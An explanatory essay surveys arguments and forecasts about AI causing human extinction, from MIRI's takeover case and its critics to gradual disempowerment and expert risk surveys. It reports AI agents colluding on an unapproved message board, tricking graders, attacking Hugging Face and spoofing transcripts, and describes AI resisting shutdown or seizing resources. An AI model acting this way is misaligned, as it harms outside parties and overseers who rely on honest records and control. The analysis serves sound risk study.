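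The premise that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones rests on how developers build these systems. They run a learning process that adjusts a huge network of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals in directly. Nobody can yet read the network well enough to tell what goals it contains. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and so produced people with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led them to good nutrition and now leads many of them to junk food. An AI could similarly learn to pursue something that accompanies good results only in training. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, as distinct from a failure of outer alignment, in which developers choose the wrong target.

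MIRI argues that almost any goal would give an AI system reason to stay in operation, keep that goal and control more resources, even if the system had no survival instinct. A system that people have switched off cannot complete its task, and one whose goal they have changed will no longer work towards the old one.

MIRI thinks attempts at correction would fail mainly because people cannot rehearse them. Engineers usually improve a technology by fixing it after it fails, but here a single failure might kill everyone. They can learn only so much from safe tests, since a system with no real opportunity to take power may behave differently from one that has it. A cautious company could stop, but its rivals might carry on. If MIRI is right, superintelligence is the clearest example of a dangerous technology that arrives before the means to control it, because people could prove that the controls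 work only by using them on the system they needed to restrain.

Finally, MIRI expects a superintelligence to win any conflict. It imagines, at a minimum, the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would still take time, but it expects such minds to find ways to need fewer of them. A superintelligence could have reason to kill people without hating them, because it could put the air, water, food and sunlight they depend on to other uses, and because people might build a rival to it. MIRI also suggests that waste and heat from rapid construction could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

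Some optimists reply that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. They cite the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the principle stops working when one side gains more by overpowering the other. After people invented cars, they stopped employing horses, and many of the surplus animals were made into glue. This answers the appeal to Ricardo well, but it assumes that an AI would lose little by overpowering people. An AI that still relied on them to run mines, ports and power stations would lose a great deal by attacking them.

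### Which premises do critics reject?

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not inspect a brain or reward a particular thought, whereas developers can examine and adjust every number in a network, run the same system thousands of times and reward exactly the behaviour they want. They also point out that current models mostly do what people ask. MIRI would reply that good behaviour in training cannot show what a system would do with a real chance of taking power. That may be true, but then almost no reassuring result could count against MIRI's view until it was too late. This is a reason both to be cautious about superintelligence and to doubt that anyone can know its goals will be wrong.

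In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the premise about power for rational agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but found no similar bias towards acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. However, developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems for long tasks in which money, access and computing power are often useful, so the premise may fit real AI better than it fits Gallow's agents.

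Other critics think people would have more time to correct mistakes than MIRI allows. One commenter on the website LessWrong objected that *The Problem* relies on very fast progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, and asked whether it would matter if researchers had about three years to work with near-human systems first. During that time they could study real failures and use the systems to improve safety. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI to solve alignment, but researchers would still learn much more from three years of experience than from a single attempt.

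Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the dispute about rogue AI distracts from a more basic danger, which is the power that superintelligence would give anyone who used it, including the power to create new weapons. Someone who rejects every premise about an AI's goals could therefore still have reason to worry.

### What the events of 2026 show

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence about several of the premises. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with a set of challenges called ExploitGym. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved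 message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the agents' discussion concerned "impossible" challenges, which they aimed to pass by tricking the software that marked their answers. The attack seems to have grown out of their efforts to understand that software, rather than from any intent to harm anyone.

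This is strong evidence that an AI's goals can differ from the intended ones. OpenAI wanted an honest measure of hacking skill, but the agents pursued a high score. They also broke into another organisation's computers to get that score, which gives some support to the premise about power.

The evidence about correction is mixed. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which is worrying because people rely on such records to learn what an agent has done. But the investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, and they considered the agents' judgement and reliability much worse than those of human researchers.

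The attack shows very little about extinction. The agents were trying to get a test score, and the findings do not suggest that they tried to gain lasting power over people or could have kept it. The investigation was brief and covered only behaviour connected with the attack, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

An earlier METR assessment, from February and March 2026, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a second-hand summary, the agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made those operations very resistant to a determined effort to shut them down. If the summary is accurate, people could still correct these systems in early 2026, though this may not be true of later models.

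In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The decision shows that such failures continued in a newer model, and that a company can find them and withhold a release because of them. It does not show that the model could have caused a catastrophe. Withholding a model from the public also does not remove all the danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

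The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Hinton and Bengio helped found modern AI, so their concern deserves attention, but the rapid progress they describe is still a forecast. The paper bears mainly on how soon very capable systems might arrive and how long people would have to correct them. Even a very fast explosion would lead to extinction only if the resulting systems had dangerous goals or people used them to do enormous harm.

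### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They accept that AI's effects will be large, and use "normal" to mean that people can adapt to AI and remain in control of it.

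Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory may improve a model within months, but a hospital or electricity company has to test it, retrain staff, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences, which would give people time to notice failures.

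Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do little without money, permissions and access to machines, and people can limit all of these. Engineers already protect other systems by restricting permissions, monitoring behaviour and building in ways to stop or reverse mistakes. None of these measures requires a perfect solution to alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would usually fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They therefore favour making society more resilient rather than restricting AI to a few companies, which could concentrate power and create new weaknesses.

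The writer Scott Alexander replied in 2025 that AI was already spreading much faster than this. Individuals can start using it before their employers reorganise, and an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for anyone else. MIRI would add that a strategic system might behave well in minor jobs to gain more authority.

Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until companies built something far more general than the systems of the time, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and people deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive.

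The Hugging Face attack is a problem for one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because slow adoption could not have prevented it. The agents reached an outside organisation during a test, before any customer had decided to trust them. But the attack supports their advice about permissions and monitoring, and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model fits their view that companies respond to failures. Their prediction about the wider economy covers decades, so one year's events cannot settle it.

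### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take the future out of human hands even if no AI system ever rebelled. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less visibly, because these institutions cannot work without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence and, by doing so, weaken the influence people have through votes, strikes and purchases.

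| Institution | Why it now depends on people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms produce | Firms use AI instead, and wages no longer pay for most spending |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on work, and machines enforce the law |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so the most destructive ones tend to die out with their followers | AI systems create ideas and spread them among themselves |

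In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that kept employing people would lose business to firms that used AI instead. People would then have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Families and employers who expected this might invest less in human skills, which would make AI even more competitive.

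A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can often ignore their people. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces could remove that last check.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to protect people from another could shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would come to depend on the state for money as it stopped depending on them for taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and then gain more wealth from the laws that followed.

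At first people might become richer while losing control. Suppose human activity makes up 90 per cent of an economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while activity directed by AI makes up 10 per cent and grows by 10 per cent a year. After 50 years people would be about 2.7 times as rich, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 17 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because AI companies or AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. If this continued everywhere and nobody could reverse it, humanity could go extinct without anyone intending it.

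The argument is right that the need for people's work protects them today, but it probably overstates how much. Governments support pensioners and disabled people who do not work, because these people vote and others care about them. Norway remained a strong democracy after growing rich from oil because its institutions were already well established. This suggests that countries would be safer if they settled who owns AI and who shares in its income before human work lost most of its value. But institutions have never been tested in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

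*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If mass unemployment from AI caused a financial crisis or political revolt, investment in AI might fall while people still had the power to change course.

Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop humans from losing influence to AI, and that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. They suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national income and how many major company decisions AI makes. These could reveal a loss of influence, but not when it had become irreversible.

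### Who would intend the killing?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They define omnicide as killing all or almost all humans, so some of their scenarios would fall short of extinction.

| Who intends to kill | How it might happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines become the main producers, consumers and voters, solar panels replace farms, and people starve |
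| States | Automated rules for military retaliation turn small border violations into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity to end uses AI to help it |
| AI itself | An AI system decides to kill people |

The five categories cover every case, because a disaster either involves an intention to kill or does not, and any intention has to belong to someone or something. If a disaster fits several categories, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the first that applies. They also count a disaster as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and the killing spread to almost everyone.

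Under these rules, a superintelligence that destroyed humanity as a side effect of using the Earth's resources, as MIRI fears, might count as an unintentional disaster, even though it would be an obvious loss of control. The classification is more useful for showing which harms alignment would not prevent. An AI that obeyed its users could still help a state, a company or a small group to kill, and it could contribute to an economy that no longer fed people.

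The scenarios show that this kind of outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have examined ways AI could lead to a major war and think it is unlikely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and people still supervise important decisions. The scenario involving states depends on governments removing that supervision, which makes it a useful warning about automated retaliation.

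Another classification, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), combines several features, including intent and the number of agents involved. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many systems, with no single triggering event. Testing one model before release would therefore do little to prevent it. Much of the work would have to come after release, in deciding how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

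### How far is severe disruption from extinction?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an account of AI causing human extinction needs separate evidence for each step after the initial disaster, from the spread of the damage to the survivors' failure to recover. Evidence that an agent can break into a computer supports only the beginning of such an account. Many accounts of AI disaster instead describe a terrible event in detail and then assume that everyone dies.

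Besides extinction, they count permanent collapse and the permanent loss of human influence as existential outcomes. People could lose their influence without any disaster, so the total existential risk is:

c × (1 − q) + (1 − c) × d

Here c is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, q is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, and d is the chance of a permanent outcome if no such catastrophe happens. With invented values of 10 per cent for c, 95 per cent for q and 2 per cent for d, there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a permanent outcome after a catastrophe and a 1.8 per cent chance of one without a catastrophe, or 2.3 per cent in total. A study of spectacular disasters would therefore miss most of the risk in this example.

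Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the real values, and their framework cannot show which side is right about AI. MIRI could accept every step and still argue that a superintelligence would deliberately defeat each defence. But the framework shows why a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence of extinction risk on its own, because a system's effect also depends on how independently it acts, what it has access to, how long it keeps operating and how well people can interrupt it.

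Michael Vermeer, who led a 2025 RAND study on AI and human extinction, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues examined whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate.

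| Means | RAND's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably could not cause extinction | Even if all of the more than 12,000 warheads exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter |
| Engineered pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Disease could reach most people, but an AI would also have to kill communities that had isolated themselves |
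| Ordinary global warming | Would not cause extinction | People could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles |
| Far more powerful greenhouse gases | Could make the whole Earth uninhabitable | A few hundred million tonnes might be enough, but an AI would have to get them made despite international monitoring |

The team also concluded that an AI could succeed only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while concealing its purpose, and kept operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve but is not absurd to discuss. He opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends measures such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, tightening limits on powerful greenhouse gases and improving disease monitoring, which would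 reduce other risks too.

The study usefully corrects arguments that go straight from intelligence to extinction. It is strongest on nuclear war, where other research also finds that some people would survive even in severe cases. It is weaker as evidence of a general limit on what AI could do, because the team examined only methods that people already understand, and MIRI's argument is that a superintelligence would invent others. But that argument is difficult to test, since no study of known weapons could refute it.

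MIRI would also reject the requirement that an AI aim at extinction, because a system could kill everyone as a side effect of some other project. RAND concluded that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident, but those scenarios did not include an industrial economy that grew until the planet could no longer support people. Such an economy would have to run without human workers, though. Present-day AI depends on people to make chips, repair power lines and run mines, so a system that killed them all would soon stop working too. This dependence would protect people less as robots took over the work, and it would not prevent an AI from gaining control while keeping people alive.

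## How are the risks compared, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Researchers who compare the hazards usually rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction this century and put natural disasters near the bottom. They agree far less about the size of each risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a one in 100 chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100, while the median skilled forecaster gave one in 10,000. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past rate to check these estimates against, and they can be trusted only as far as the methods used to produce them.

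### The main estimates

The best-known early figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey at a 2008 Oxford conference. Ord published his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. All these estimates are now historical, since they predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

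Two newer surveys focus on AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the findings. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 and published their answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

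Every figure in the table except Ord's is a median, so about half of each group gave a higher answer and half a lower one. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Who gave the estimate | Date | Outcome and time span | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
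| Tournament experts | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |
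| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no end date | 10% | – | – | – |
| Institute's panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – |
| Institute's panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 15% |

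### Which ranking survives?

The rows measure very different outcomes. Ord's figure for AI includes a future in which people live on but have permanently lost control. The tournament's organisers counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, although some populations have recovered from far smaller numbers. The death of a tenth of humanity would mean more than 820 million deaths today, but civilisation could probably recover. The 10 per cent in the AI Impacts row is therefore hardly comparable with the 10 per cent in the last row.

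AI ranks highest for extinction or existential catastrophe in every row that compares hazards, though in 2008 it tied with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), at 5 per cent each. Such weapons rarely appear in recent comparisons, which shows that these lists reflect the concerns of their time. Estimates for natural hazards are low throughout. Ord puts their combined risk at about one in 10,000 a century.

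Estimates differ on whether engineered pathogens or nuclear war is the greater threat to humanity's survival. Ord, the Oxford participants and the tournament's experts all chose pathogens. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction, and they also ranked it above AI as a possible cause of a tenth of humanity dying. Which hazard ranks as the most dangerous therefore depends on whether the outcome considered is extinction or a smaller catastrophe.

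In the tournament, experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity about four times as high as superforecasters did, but the chance of one causing extinction 100 times as high. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for the smaller catastrophe suggests, roughly, that experts expected about one in three such pandemics to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in 80. Most of their disagreement about pathogens was therefore about what would happen to the survivors, the stage for which there is least evidence.

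Agreement that AI ranks first is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who gave these estimates were not independent of one another. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom worked at the same Oxford institute. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts and 9 per cent of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main causes. Still, the superforecasters, though generally sceptical, also ranked AI first for extinction.

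Ord said that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He has explained his 10 per cent for AI as a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of the future. He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers, and thought the total risk would be about one in three if they did not. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For biotechnology and AI, he judged that some developments had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He did not publish a new table of estimates.

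### What surveys of AI researchers measure

AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. The organisers received answers from about 10 per cent of the 19,874 addresses, and 1,580 people remained after they removed those invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more.

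*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had produced a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The median doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10. The increase is probably real but smaller than the doubling suggests.

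Small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers as much as a year of progress in AI. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for AI advances in general, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. In the later survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but did not give an even chance that all occupations could be automated until 2098.

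The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect among the public. When it asked people for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. People who think in percentages may rarely consider any number below 1%. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who had usually formed an opinion beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. It is unclear how much weaker, but even a hundredfold effect would make most of the table misleading.

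Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before a Harvard event began, among people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less. It also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, though a researcher could put the risk at 10 per cent and still worry more about something else.

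Other reports use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed, with the threshold for "catastrophic" set at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single cyberattack or financial crash could cause losses that large without threatening anyone's survival.

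Estimates by individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade, Geoffrey Irving at about 50 per cent with no stated date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly at 70 per cent within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a probability means little without its time span and assumptions. The time span can become confused even within one article. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above the article says "this decade", which would end in about four years.

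More answers do not necessarily mean more evidence, either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer matched the newest human median. But language models learn from what people write, including reports of these surveys, so this agreement adds almost no evidence.

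### How the forecasting tournament worked

Ordinary forecasting contests reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for extinction, because feedback arrives slowly and there are few good early signs of who is right. Contests also can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, since no one would survive to be paid. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore offered participants money for accurate short-term forecasts, for written arguments that helped others, and for predicting what other participants would say.

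The tournament ran for four months from June 2022 with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. People first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the organisers combined the teams so that the two groups could argue. Finally, each combined team read another team's case and could revise its own forecasts.

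Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The gap over AI was the widest in percentage points and stayed wide. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

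The format may also have discouraged persuasion. Several participants later recalled exchanging written comments slowly with mostly anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for feedback. A reader of the results noted that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. Belonging to a recognisable side could also have made people stubborn.

Participants' general outlook probably affected their estimates more than any detail about AI did. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, although the evidence about each hazard is very different. Some people start from the fact that humanity has survived so far, and want strong evidence before they estimate more than a tiny probability of extinction. Others start from the argument that a more capable species usually displaces a less capable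 one, and want to know why AI would be an exception. Each side can accept most of the other's facts without changing its estimates much.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

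The two groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause such severe harm, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would happen and how bad it would be, rather than whether AI could ever be dangerous.

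### How the short-term forecasts have fared

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

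The overall record doesn't support concluding that the experts are also right about extinction. The two groups had almost the same accuracy across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. Most importantly, more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

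The mistakes about AI still matter for anyone whose estimate depended on slow progress. The median expert on the institute's panel puts the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow. A forecaster who accepted those figures and saw a one in ten chance of rapid progress would put the overall risk at 2.8 per cent. If events persuaded the forecaster that rapid and slow progress were equally likely, that estimate would rise to 6 per cent.

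That is a large change, but it does not affect the steps after rapid progress. We learn little from an AI winning a mathematics medal about whether it would seek power, whether people could stop it, or whether anyone would survive. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but by then a century-long forecast will have been tested for only eight years.

### Four ways to produce a number

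In a 2020 review in the journal *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox examined methods for estimating the probability of existential hazards. They judged each method by its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and how useful its results were to policymakers. They found no single best method, but they were more critical of people in the field for repeating figures from poor applications of each method when better ones existed.

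**Track records.** The simplest method counts how often something has happened. It works well for asteroids, which have left craters, and for setting an upper limit on the natural extinction rate, but badly for recent dangers. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, this record is compatible with any yearly risk up to about 3.6 per cent. A risk that high would make nuclear war almost certain within a century or so. The record also doesn't show how many people a war would kill.

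Scientists can use models to calculate an event's effects from what they know about its causes, as they have for the climate after a nuclear war. A model can cover events that have never happened, and other researchers can test its parts separately. But the result may depend mainly on an assumption the model does not explain, such as how much of a city would burn or whether countries would stop exporting food.

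**Fault trees** are diagrams that engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Where several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their chances. In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious false warning of nuclear attack, a 5 per cent chance that officers fail to recognise it as false, and a 20 per cent chance that a leader then launches missiles. The yearly risk by this route is 0.1 per cent. A separate 0.05 per cent risk of an unauthorised launch would bring the total to about 0.15 per cent. The method's main strength is that it shows where improvement would help. In this example, halving the chance that officers fail to recognise a false warning would cut the total risk by a third.

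Fault trees leave out any route the analyst has not thought of, so they can give figures that are too low. They also mislead if the analyst forgets that one failure can make the next more likely. The same problem can affect any estimate that multiplies a series of probabilities, including Carlsmith's for AI.

**Expert judgement.** Every figure in the table came from asking people, because this is easy and can cover any hazard. In the better versions, organisers can test experts with questions whose answers only the organisers know and give more weight to those who do well, or ask experts to discuss their reasons and answer again. In the tournament's short-term questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

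*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a possible shared error of this kind. People have tended to predict that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit the pattern perfectly, since its median date was 45 years away in 2016 and about 18 years away by the end of 2024.

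### When the calculation may be wrong

Very small estimates face a further difficulty, which Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The risk that matters also includes the possibility that it is not:

total risk = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

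Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists published upper limits on the chance that it would destroy the Earth, ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in 50 million. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the one in 50 million figure contains a serious mistake, and that the real risk would then be one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake adds one in 10 million to the risk, five times as much as the calculation itself, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

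The formula can still give a tiny risk, because the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed may also be tiny. Most experiments are harmless even when the reasoning about them is bad. A second argument for safety also helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For colliders, one such argument is that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and planets for billions of years, with much more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. If each of two independent arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

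Errors in reasoning matter less for high estimates of risk than for low ones. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an estimate of 10 per cent is baseless and the true risk is zero, the overall estimate falls only to 9 per cent. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example, the same degree of doubt raised a one-in-a-million estimate a thousandfold.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie tried to estimate the risk of extinction without considering any hazard. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity survives for millions of years, trillions more will follow, and people alive today will have been among the first. Carter and Leslie thought this would be a surprising coincidence, and concluded that people should expect humanity to end sooner than other evidence suggests.

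Suppose that only two futures are possible. In one, humanity dies out soon, after 200 billion people have lived. In the other, 200 trillion people live in total. Before considering their own place in history, people give the early end a 1 per cent chance. If they then reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, the chance of being any particular person, such as the 100-billionth, is 1,000 times greater in the smaller population. The odds for an early end change from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1:

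(1/99) × 1,000 ≈ 10

The chance of an early end has risen from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, without any new information about weapons, disease or AI.

The main objection, which the philosopher Dennis Dieks raised in the 1990s, is that this reasoning ignores how likely a person was to exist in the first place. A future with 1,000 times as many people has 1,000 times as many chances to include any given person. If people count their own existence as evidence for the larger population, they must divide the odds of an early end by 1,000, which returns the chance to exactly 1 per cent.

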